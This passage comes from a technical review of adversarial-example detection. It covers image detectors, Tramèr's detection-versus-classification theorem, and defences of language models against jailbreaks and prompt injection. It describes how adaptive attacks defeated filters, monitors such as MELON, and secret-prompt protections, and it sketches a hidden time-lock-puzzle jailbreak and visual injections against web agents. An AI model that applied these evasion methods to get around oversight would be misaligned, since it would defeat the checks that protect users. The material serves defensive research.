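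Distances in the table are average L2 distances from the original image, and all the attacks tried to produce a chosen wrong label. Without a defence, the average distance was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on the CIFAR-10 network used for Metzen's detector.

| Defence | What it examines | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label for attacks, Grosse and colleagues | Image | 98.5% detected on MNIST | Always succeeds on MNIST, distance 2.26 |
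| Separate detector network, Gong and colleagues | Image | 98% detected on MNIST | Always succeeds on MNIST, distance 2.31 |
| Detector network, Metzen and colleagues | Hidden layer | 81% detected on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Defeats it on CIFAR-10, distance 0.227 |
| Principal components, Hendrycks and Gimpel | Image | Detected on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Defeats it by leaving the later components unchanged |
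| Reduced image, Bhagoji and colleagues | Image | – | Needs less change than on an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of activations, Li and Li | Hidden layers | False positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10 | – |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, Grosse and colleagues | Whole sets of images | Not detected on either dataset | – |
| Kernel density, Feinman and colleagues | Last hidden layer | Detected on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Defeats it on MNIST, distance 3.81 |
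| Dropout, Feinman and colleagues | Variation in the output | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, distance 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring, Li and Li | Blurred image | Undoes 80% of low-confidence attacks | Needs no more change than without the defence |

The three methods based on hidden activations had no clear advantage. Carlini and Wagner's copy of Metzen's detector recognised simple attacks 99% of the time but did much worse against their stronger static attack. They found the detector hard to train, so a better copy might have had fewer false positives. The adaptive attack increased the distance from the original image by only a third, to 0.227. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that distance changes each colour value by about one level out of 256.

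Li and Li applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the activations at each convolutional layer. They then passed the results through a series of simple classifiers and accepted an image only if every classifier accepted it. They reported that the first classifier caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. Against Carlini and Wagner's static attack on MNIST, that classifier caught 62% with 37% false positives. Because any one classifier could reject an image, the full series rejected nearly every clean image.

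On CIFAR-10, the kernel density detector failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The attacked image had a higher density than its original 80% of the time. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it until its density was above the median for training images. The resulting changes were large enough for people to begin to notice. They needed only 100 random training images to estimate the density.

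Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector shows how a property of a dataset can look like a property of attacks. They found that adversarial examples have unusual values along the directions in which natural images vary least. On MNIST, those directions mostly correspond to border pixels, which are nearly always black in the original digits but which a typical attack brightens slightly. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference disappeared on that dataset.

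Dropout was the most effective of the ten, but it detects attacks from the output and uses the hidden layers only as a source of randomness. The first adaptive attack on it, using G, failed to evade detection on 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner realised that the detector's score came from output probabilities, which vary too widely in size for the optimiser to handle well. They replaced the objective with an average over several random versions of the network, much as EOT does, and the attack then succeeded 98% of the time.

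Keeping the detector secret gave little protection. Metzen and colleagues had argued that access to the detector is a stronger assumption than access to the classifier, because a system need not show its detector's output to anyone. But when an attacker knew the classifier and trained a substitute for Metzen's detector, 84% of the resulting attacks also evaded the real one. Making the attacks more confident raised this to 98% but increased distortion by 28%. An attacker using separate training images succeeded against the kernel density detector with no additional distortion.

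Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separated adversarial examples from natural images. Such a property may still exist, but their conclusion undermines the assumption behind kernel density and LID that an attacked image must have unusual activations because the change to it was artificial.

### Joining three detectors

Detectors can be combined so that an image has to look normal in several ways at once. He et al. combined the detectors of Gong, Metzen and Feinman on CIFAR-10. Gong's detector examines the image itself, and the other two examine hidden activations. The system rejected an image if any of the three flagged it.

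He and colleagues only had to make a small change to the attack's formula for G, replacing the single detector's score with the highest of the three detectors' scores, because the combined system accepts an image only when that highest score is below zero. The average L2 distance needed rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three. Either distance, spread evenly over the image, would change each value by less than one brightness level.

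They also checked how often an attack built to evade one detector evaded another by chance.

| Attack built to evade | Also evades Gong | Also evades Metzen | Also evades Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

The kernel density detector added almost nothing to Gong's or Metzen's, since it accepted more than nine in ten of the images built to evade them. Gong's and Metzen's detectors each caught about half the attacks designed for the other, so combining them would help against an attacker who knew about only one. An attacker who knew about both could optimise against them together, and the small increase in distance this required shows that evading one hardly interfered with evading the other.

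### Do early layers constrain the attacker more?

Jonas and Evans expected a detector that covers many layers to be harder to evade, because the attacker would also have to control the activations in the early layers. The altered photograph of a car that Serban and colleagues reproduce suggests why this might work. To get the photograph labelled as a dog, an attacker wants the late activations to look like those for a dog. But the picture still shows a car, so the early activations should look like those for a car, and a monitor could flag the mismatch.

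Static tests give this idea some support. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated abnormal images, including those made with DeepFool, from normal ones better than the final layer did. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) extends Metzen's method by attaching a detector to every intermediate layer and combining their outputs. Across four attacks, the combined detectors averaged 92.74% accuracy on one dataset and 90.53% on another.

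Results against adaptive attacks are less encouraging. Carlini and Wagner attached their copy of Metzen's detector to the output of the first residual block, an early stage of the network, and still evaded it with tiny changes to the image. Gong's detector, which examines the image itself, fared no better. Early activations depend closely on the pixels, so a tiny change to a natural image usually changes them very little, leaving a monitor there with little to detect.

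Covering more layers may also add fewer constraints than it seems. Lee and colleagues reduced each layer to a single score before combining the scores. An attacker on CIFAR-10 can adjust 3,072 pixel values but has to bring only a handful of scores into the normal range. Natural images vary, so the attacker doesn't have to match exact scores. A monitor that checked whether the early and late layers matched would constrain the attacker more, but the attacker could include that check in the attack's objective too.

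Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked two activation monitors, with full knowledge of each, as baselines for their own verifier. One was a simple classifier trained on activations, and the other was a simplified Mahalanobis detector that ignored how activations vary together. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, between 97% and 100% of the attacks that fooled the image classifier also evaded these monitors on all three datasets. Another recent detector, by Gao and colleagues, compares the outputs of saved models, so its adaptive test doesn't show how well monitoring hidden layers works.

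The attacked images even scored as more normal than clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a random attacked image had a more suspicious Mahalanobis score than a random clean one only 0.55% of the time. The full version used by Lee and colleagues might be somewhat harder to evade because it covers correlations between activations and combines several layers, but an attacker can compute its gradient just as easily.

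Vashagh and Razavi-Far directly tested whether activations help their verifier, which 57% of such attacks evaded on CIFAR-10. During training, they recorded the typical values of up to 256 informative activations for each class, taken from late layers. They then generated attacks that imitated those values for the wrong class, so that the verifier would learn to recognise well-disguised images. Without the imitation, 51% of attacks evaded the verifier, so using activations made it slightly worse at detecting attacks, although it improved accuracy on clean images. They tried only one weight for the imitation, and another might work better.

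The finished verifier does not use hidden activations. Like Metzen's retrained detector nine years earlier, it is resistant because it was trained on attacks aimed at the detector. Neither experiment isolates the early layers, so the reply by Jonas and Evans could still be right. Supporting it would require a detector that withstands an attacker who optimises against every monitored layer, and that does better than the same detector restricted to the output.

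## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

A detector only has to recognise that someone has altered an image, while a robust classifier also has to work out what the image originally showed. Designers of detectors have therefore tended to treat detection as easier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, a system that may reject images can withstand changes about twice as large as one that must always answer, but no larger.

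### Errors with and without the option to reject

The proof treats a classifier and its detector as one system f, which returns either a label or ⊥, meaning "reject". For a system that never rejects, the robust risk at distance ε is

E[ max over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x′) ≠ y } ]

Here 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so this risk is one minus the robust accuracy under a perfect attack. For a system that can reject, the robust risk with detection is

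E[ max over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ]

An altered image now counts as an error only if the system accepts it and gives it a wrong label. The unaltered image x still has to get the right label, so a system that rejects everything has a risk of 100%.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector has a robust risk β at distance ε. Tramèr's theorem turns it into a classifier that never rejects and has a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier works like this:

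1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, pick a label at random.

To see why this works, suppose ε is 8/255 and the detector is robust on a photograph x of a cat. This means that it labels x "cat" and that it either labels each image within 8/255 of x "cat" or rejects it. The attacker changes x by at most 4/255 to produce x̂.

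If the detector accepts x̂, the label must be "cat", because x̂ is within 8/255 of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must succeed, because x is within 4/255 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.

The search may find a different accepted image first. That image is at most 4/255 from x̂, and x̂ is at most 4/255 from x, so by the triangle inequality the image is at most 8/255 from x. The detector accepts it, so its label must also be "cat".

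The new classifier is therefore robust at 4/255 on every image where the detector was robust at 8/255. It also loses no clean accuracy, because it repeats every label the detector gives to an unaltered image.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. If up to two digits may flip, a receiver who gets 011 knows something went wrong but not which bit the sender meant. If at most one digit may flip, the bit must have been 1. The code can therefore detect up to two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's comparison, a clean image is like a valid codeword and an adversarial example is like a garbled message.

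### From a classifier to a detector

The theorem also has a converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, the detector searches for an image within ε/2 of x̂ that the classifier labels differently from x̂, and rejects x̂ if it finds one.

Suppose an attacker changes the cat by 8/255 and the classifier labels the result "dog". The image halfway between the two is only 4/255 from each. If the classifier is robust at 4/255 on the original, it labels the halfway image "cat", so the search finds a disagreement and the detector rejects. (This step needs a halfway point, which exists for L2 and L∞ but not for every possible distance.)

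Converting the classifier into a detector lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects unaltered images that lie within ε/2 of a boundary between labels. The detector's clean accuracy is guaranteed only to match the classifier's robust accuracy. For example, a classifier with 94% clean accuracy and 84% robust accuracy at 4/255 would give a detector that might accept and correctly label only 84% of clean images.

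A certified classifier can serve as a fast, approximate detector by rejecting any input it cannot certify. Wong and Kolter (2017) describe such a method in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. It is guaranteed to flag every adversarial example within the perturbation budget, but it also flags some clean images.

### What a claim of 90% implies

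Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier achieves 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Most researchers would have been sceptical, because the best known figure at the time was about 79%. The second is that a detector achieves 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. By the theorem, this implies a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, even though the detector claim sounds more modest than the first.

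Classifiers have improved since then. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, so their accuracy at 4/255 has to be estimated. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took an adversarially trained network and replaced activations close to their average with the average. The resulting network is 75.28% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255 and about 94% accurate on clean images. Its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between the two, and the midpoint is about 84%. The midpoint for the 2025 vision transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues is about 85%.

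The true values are probably somewhat higher. The network Tramèr used for comparison lost accuracy slowly at first and then faster, with 85% at 2/255, 79% at 4/255, 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. A network trained for 4/255 might do better. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would therefore probably still imply a new record, but it would beat the old one by a few points instead of eleven.

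The same claim at 16/255 would be much more surprising, because it would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. That is about 15 percentage points above today's best and equal to the ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues predict.

A classifier that never rejects an input counts as a detector under Tramèr's definition, so the best networks already score about 75% at 8/255. Without a breakthrough in classification, rejecting inputs could raise that by ten points or a little more, to roughly the accuracy that classifiers have at 4/255.

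### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 detectors. Some of their designers had reported only error rates, from which he calculated a minimum:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + clean error)

Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues, for example, tested a detector on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 4. Its false positive rate was 20%, it missed 19% of attacks, and the classifier got 5% of clean images wrong. Subtracting these three error rates from 100% leaves 56%, so the result implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2. The best known classifier had 10% robust accuracy at that distance.

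The table lists seven of the 14. Earlier sections described the designs and weaknesses of several of these. The last column shows the best robust accuracy Tramèr found for a classifier at half the detector's distance.

| Detector | What it examines | Dataset and distance | Claimed, with detection | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Activations | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
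| Feinman and colleagues | Activations and output | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| NIC | Activations | CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | Output under noise | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | Change in output | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Image | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

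The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any then known, often by a wide margin. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Tramèr compares this to one of computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning signs of a mistaken proof, which is that the method seems to give a much stronger result that its authors never mention.

The largest detection claims remain implausible even though classifiers have improved. The Mahalanobis result implies 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 10/255, but today's best networks reach about 75% even at the smaller size of 8/255. The claim by Hendrycks and Gimpel implies 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, but the most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison reaches about 64% at 4/255.

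The figures were inflated mainly because most of the designers had tested only static attacks, which can be very easy to detect. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, found that even simple detectors caught AutoAttack's images at 8/255 almost perfectly, while other attacks with similar success rates were much harder to detect. If the AutoAttack result counted as robust detection, it would imply a nearly perfect classifier at 4/255.

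Some designers used adaptive attacks that were probably too weak. Raghuram and colleagues also tested their detector on MNIST with an L2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can turn one digit into another, so the reported 74% cannot be the worst case.

A claim can pass Tramèr's check and still be wrong. Two claims passed. One was for the detector of Roth and colleagues, which adaptive attacks had already defeated completely. The other was for a detector by Jha and colleagues, whose claimed robust accuracy on ImageNet was 30%, when the best classifier at half the distance had 55%.

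### Certified detectors

Certified figures are a cleaner test of the factor of two, because a weak attack cannot inflate them. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) trained a network with an extra output for rejection. They calculated how far each output could move under any change within the attacker's budget, and certified an image if every such change led to the right label or a rejection.

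On CIFAR-10, their detector had a certified accuracy of 36% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Tramèr compared it with a certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues, which never rejects inputs and had 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. Each detector result is within three points of the classifier's result at half the distance. At 8/255, rejection added only about three points. The detector's clean accuracy was also low, at 44% for the 8/255 budget and 34% for the 16/255 budget.

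Two pairs of figures are not much evidence, and Tramèr concedes that the theorem is less informative about certified accuracy. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every permitted image, so a slow classifier with much better certified accuracy would not be surprising. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, have since extended the method to networks with several outputs for rejection.

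### Why reading activations does not raise the ceiling

The proof only requires running the detector on images and recording what it returns. A detector may examine pixels, compare outputs or read every hidden layer, but the input determines all of these. Using activations may make it easier to build a good detector, but the link between detection and classification still holds. The result also extends to detectors that make random choices.

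Some known limits on classifiers therefore apply to detectors too. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed tasks on which any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at a certain distance. On those tasks, any detector with equally high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at twice that distance.

Detectors that have faced strong adaptive attacks are still far below the ceiling. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier missed 57% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. If nearly every attack fooled the undefended classifier, the system protected at most about 43% of images, while the best classifiers that never reject an input protect about 75%.

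### When rejection has a cost

Tramèr's definition lets a system reject any altered image without penalty, however small the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows how large a weakness this can hide. A defence called CCAT had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.4, and rejected under 2% of clean digits. But for 99.3% of the digits, some change of 0.02 or less was enough to make it reject, so an attacker who wanted to disable the system rather than fool it could almost always do so.

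Chen and colleagues therefore count rejection as an error if the change is smaller than αε, where α is between 0 and 1. For tasks with two labels, they proved that a detector can be built from any classifier by rejecting inputs close to its boundary. With the best choice of margin, the classifier has to be robust at

(1 + α)/2 · ε

If α is 0, this is Tramèr's ε/2. If α is 0.5, a detector for changes of 8/255 needs a classifier robust at 6/255 instead of 4/255. If α is 1, rejection gives no advantage. An operator who must not reject slightly altered images, such as the maker of a self-driving car, should therefore expect an advantage smaller than the factor of two.

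### How much could unlimited computing time help?

The classifier in the theorem has to search too many images to be run in practice. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine brightness levels, so the search covers about 10²⁹³¹ images. A gradient method could search faster but might miss the images that the detector accepts. The theorem therefore does not rule out that fast detectors are easier to build than fast classifiers.

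Tramèr doubts that letting a classifier run more slowly would, by itself, make it much more robust. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, on a simple artificial task, greater robustness requires more training data however much computing power is available. They also found that adversarial training could reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty was in extending that robustness to new images. The classifier in Tramèr's theorem needs no more training data than the detector does, and uses its extra computation only after training.

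Later theory gives some reason to question this. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task on which a defence that does extra computation after receiving the input is provably stronger than any fixed model with the same training budget. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, and the task has many correct answers per input, unlike image classification. For images, the paper cites 2022 tests by Francesco Croce and colleagues, who examined defences that do extra computation at run time and found that none of those they tested improved on ordinary ones.

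A defender can also improve on the theorem's limits by using more information. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lets the system adapt to the unlabelled test images, including attacked ones, before answering. Combined with rejection, this reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the time. Ordinary classifiers have since matched this result without adaptation or rejection.

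### Attackers and attacks outside the theorem

Robust risk assumes an attacker who finds every weakness. If a detector stops only static attackers, who don't know about it, the theorem doesn't establish how well a classifier could do, because the search for an accepted image might return a misclassified image that those attackers never found. Detection can therefore be much easier than robust classification against static attackers, as the early results for many detectors suggest.

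Robustness can also depend on the attacker's computing power. Gluch and colleagues describe work by Garg and colleagues (2020) that constructs classification tasks using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. On these tasks, some classifiers withstand every attacker with realistic computing power, but none withstands an attacker with unlimited computing power.

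The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr gives adversarial patches, which are stickers that cover one part of a picture, as an exception. A patch's size is the number of adjoining pixels it covers. Covering two small patches in opposite corners would take a single patch almost as large as the picture, so the sizes do not add up as the proof requires. A weaker version of the argument still works, because a detector that withstands any two patches yields a classifier that withstands one.

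Rejection can matter much more when the size of the attacker's change is unlimited. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues about an attacker who can move an image's features within a randomly chosen subspace. Classifiers that must always answer are provably vulnerable to this attacker, but some that can abstain are not.

Detecting an attack can be harder than answering correctly when an input has many correct answers. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compared the two tasks for attackers and defenders with limited resources. The tasks are equivalent for classification, but under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a generative task on which a system can answer attacked inputs correctly and provably cannot detect them. Disagreement between two models is a warning sign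 in classification because they cannot both be right, whereas two different paragraphs may both be good answers to the same prompt.

Jailbreaks have no distance bound, and many have no harmless original nearby whose answer a search could recover. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to study them instead. Their attacker puts a harmful request into a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A language model built to solve such puzzles can then carry out the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The model is contrived. The filter also has no access to the model's weights or internal computation, so the result does not rule out a monitor that reads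 the model's activations.

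## Do the three families work for language models?

Developers have built language-model versions of all three families. They train models on jailbreaks and prompt injections, alter prompts before the model reads them, and compare the model's responses under different conditions. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides defences into those that change the model, the input or neither. None of these defences can assume a small perturbation budget, because the attacker may write any text.

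### Training the model

For text, the set S of changes the attacker may make would have to include almost any string of words, and no algorithm searches such a set as well as PGD searches changes to pixels. The developer therefore trains on a sample of attacks, and the defence works only if later attacks resemble that sample.

StruQ, short for structured queries, dates from 2024. It protects applications that combine a trusted instruction with text from elsewhere, such as a web page:

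1. The application puts the instruction and the outside text in separate parts of the prompt, divided by reserved markers. It deletes any copy of those markers from the outside text.
2. The developer builds a training set in which some of the outside texts contain an extra instruction.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model to carry out the trusted instruction every time and to ignore the extra one.

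Meta SecAlign (2025) trains on pairs of responses, one that follows the user's instruction and one that follows the injected instruction. Training raises the probability of the first response relative to the second.

Circuit breakers, also from 2024, use fine-tuning to move the model's activations for harmful text away from their original values while keeping those for harmless text the same. A harmful response should then break down partway through. This is still a training defence, because it changes the model's parameters θ and doesn't flag anything.

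Latent adversarial training brings back a perturbation budget by letting the simulated attacker alter the activations instead of the words:

minimise over θ:  E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ, h(x) + δ, y) ]

Here h(x) is the list of activations at a chosen layer, and y is the response the developer wants. Activations vary continuously, so gradient steps work again and the attack can run inside the training loop. However, ε limits a distance between activations, and nobody knows how far a cleverly worded prompt can move them. A model may withstand every δ no larger than ε and still fail on a prompt that moves the activations further.

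The large laboratories generate attacks against their own models. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated system to write prompt injections aimed at sensitive information in realistic scenarios, then fine-tuned Gemini on those scenarios to carry out the user's original request. OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, by self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other. Self-play is closer to the method of Mądry and colleagues than training on a fixed collection of attacks is, but no one can show that the attacker model finds attacks close to the worst case.

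### Altering the prompt

Paraphrasing is the simplest form of input modification. A model rewrites the prompt, and the protected model receives only the new wording. This can disrupt an attack that depends on an exact sequence of tokens, such as a GCG suffix, much as JPEG compression removes fine detail from a picture. But many jailbreaks, such as role-plays, work through their meaning, which a faithful paraphrase keeps. Unlike an attacked picture, a persuasive prompt may contain no separate pattern to remove.

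Other methods leave the wording alone and make its source clearer. In Spotlighting, for example, an application that needs a web page summarised first inserts a marker, such as a rare symbol, between the words of the page. It then adds a standing instruction to treat marked text as material to summarise, never as a source of orders, and sends the model the marked page with the user's unmarked request. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the request also comes last in the model's input. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, adds protective text found by optimisation.

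These three methods remove nothing from the attack. They rely on the model giving more weight to the developer's text than to the attacker's, which is what a prompt injection undermines. Some versions can draw a new random marker for each request so that an attacker cannot imitate it. This secret is acceptable by Carlini and colleagues' standard because it is easy to replace. The marker doesn't help if the model still follows instructions inside the marked text.

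### Comparing responses

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks that applies the idea of randomised smoothing to text. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes some randomly chosen characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then judges whether each response is jailbroken and returns one that matches the majority. If the prompt is an attack, that response should be a refusal, so the method in effect rejects the prompt.

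If a jailbreak has a 20% chance of working on each of ten altered copies, the chance that it works on at least six and wins the vote is 0.6%. If it has a 90% chance on each copy, it wins the vote 99.8% of the time. The vote therefore protects against attacks that usually fail after alteration, but makes attacks that usually survive it slightly more reliable. A limit on the attacker's changes would make such attacks harder to find, but there is no such limit here.

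JailGuard, from 2023, also alters copies of the prompt, but it raises an alarm if the responses differ too much. This is close to feature squeezing, except that the alarm threshold has to allow for the many acceptable answers to one harmless question.

MELON avoids the problem by comparing actions instead of prose. It protects agents that make tool calls, which are commands to other programs, such as one that sends an email. As Nasr and colleagues describe it, the system works like this:

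1. Run the agent on the user's request and record its tool calls.
2. Run it again on the same tool outputs, but replace the user's request with a harmless one, to summarise those outputs.
3. Raise an alarm if the second run makes any of the same tool calls as the first.

Suppose the user asks the agent to read an email and book a meeting, and the email contains a hidden instruction to forward a file. The agent should book the meeting only in the first run, because only that run includes the request for it. If the agent forwards the file in both runs, the instruction must have come from the email. The method assumes that an injected instruction has the same effect whatever the agent's task is, and an attacker who doesn't know about the second run has no reason to make its effect depend on the task.

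Data Sentinel also depends on a secret, in this case a key. It tells a detector model to repeat the key and ignore the text under test. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has redirected it, and the system flags the text.

### Content filters

Nasr and colleagues tested four content filters. Three of them, Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small language classifiers fine-tuned on ordinary prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

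Filters are easy to add because they need no change to the main model, but they assume that attacks look different from ordinary text. This assumption is more plausible for requests for weapon instructions than for prompt injections. A sentence asking the reader to forward an invoice may be routine in one email and an attack in another, depending on who wrote it and what the user wanted. A filter given only the sentence lacks that information. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections were not obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

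### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of them with reported attack success rates close to zero. They used four search methods: gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests changes, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence they picked the method they thought most likely to succeed, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

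The table gives the main results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | Kind | Search method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Input modification | Genetic algorithm | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Input modification | Genetic algorithm | Over 95% |
| RPO | Input modification | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
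| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | Genetic algorithm | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Content filter | Genetic algorithm | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Content filter | Genetic algorithm | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Output-based detection | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Output-based detection | Genetic algorithm | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

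Static attacks had succeeded far less often. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks with injected instructions, they succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign.

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, so they warn that the figures are not comparable across defences. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a fixed phrase, whereas an attack on Meta SecAlign had to make an agent carry out an unauthorised task. PIGuard's 71% therefore does not prove that it is the best of the twelve. Comparing static and adaptive results for one defence on one benchmark is much safer, and the gaps there exceed 90 percentage points.

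The three trained defences all learned from attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues think this repeats the early failures with image classifiers, before researchers began generating attacks during training. The twelve defences they tested did not include SmoothLLM, JailGuard or latent adversarial training, which does generate attacks during training.

MELON's results show that keeping a prompt secret can add little protection. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without being told about the second run, because some of the injections it found happened to work only in the first. With full knowledge of the defence, it succeeded 95% of the time, and the search soon found injections that behaved differently in the two runs. Changing the wording of the secret request each time would probably not help much, because the attacker only needs the model to have some way to distinguish a request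 for a summary from a real task.

The human participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. Nasr and colleagues also compared attack methods directly on a set of scenarios. The participants together succeeded in every scenario, the genetic algorithm in 69%, and static attacks in none. This comparison is uneven, because hundreds of people probably put more varied effort into each scenario than one algorithm did.

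Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker generous resources because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not how many resources that would take. For example, the genetic algorithm used against the filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service need not reveal.

### Adaptive tests from 2026

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups, each meant to stop a model from revealing secrets in its prompt. The attacker was a language model that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds, and it made more than 20,000 attacks in total. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret, Gemini and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds.

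One defence used ordinary program code to check each response for a secret string before the user saw it, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This worked because the developer knew exactly what the secret was. A developer who wants to stop harmful advice, or an email that the user never asked for, has no such string to look for.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (November 2026) tested agents that browse websites in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. They built 360 pages on which an ordinary-looking pop-up leads to a fake sign-in page, a permission request or a malicious download. The screenshot does not show where the link leads. They tried a fixed version of each page, then let a language model revise it for up to ten rounds using feedback from the defence. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action before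 any alarm.

One agent received screenshots and a list of the page's clickable elements, and the other received only screenshots. The table gives attack success rates for the three defences that had helped most, and the average over all the defences tested.

| Defence | Screenshot and elements, fixed pages | Screenshot and elements, revised pages | Screenshot only, fixed pages | Screenshot only, revised pages |
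|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| SnapGuard, a filter for screenshots | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks actions against the user's task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Examples of safe reasoning in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all defences | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

Most of these defences had already failed on the fixed pages, so the headline figure of 92% is weaker evidence about adaptation than it seems. Several of them had cut the success rate of an older set of attacks to nearly zero, but those attacks stated their purpose openly. Concealing the purpose was enough to defeat most of them. SnapGuard did much better on the fixed pages, but partly by accident, because plain borders around the screenshots pushed most pages past its alarm threshold. DeAction also provided protection, but it raised false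 alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs on the first agent.

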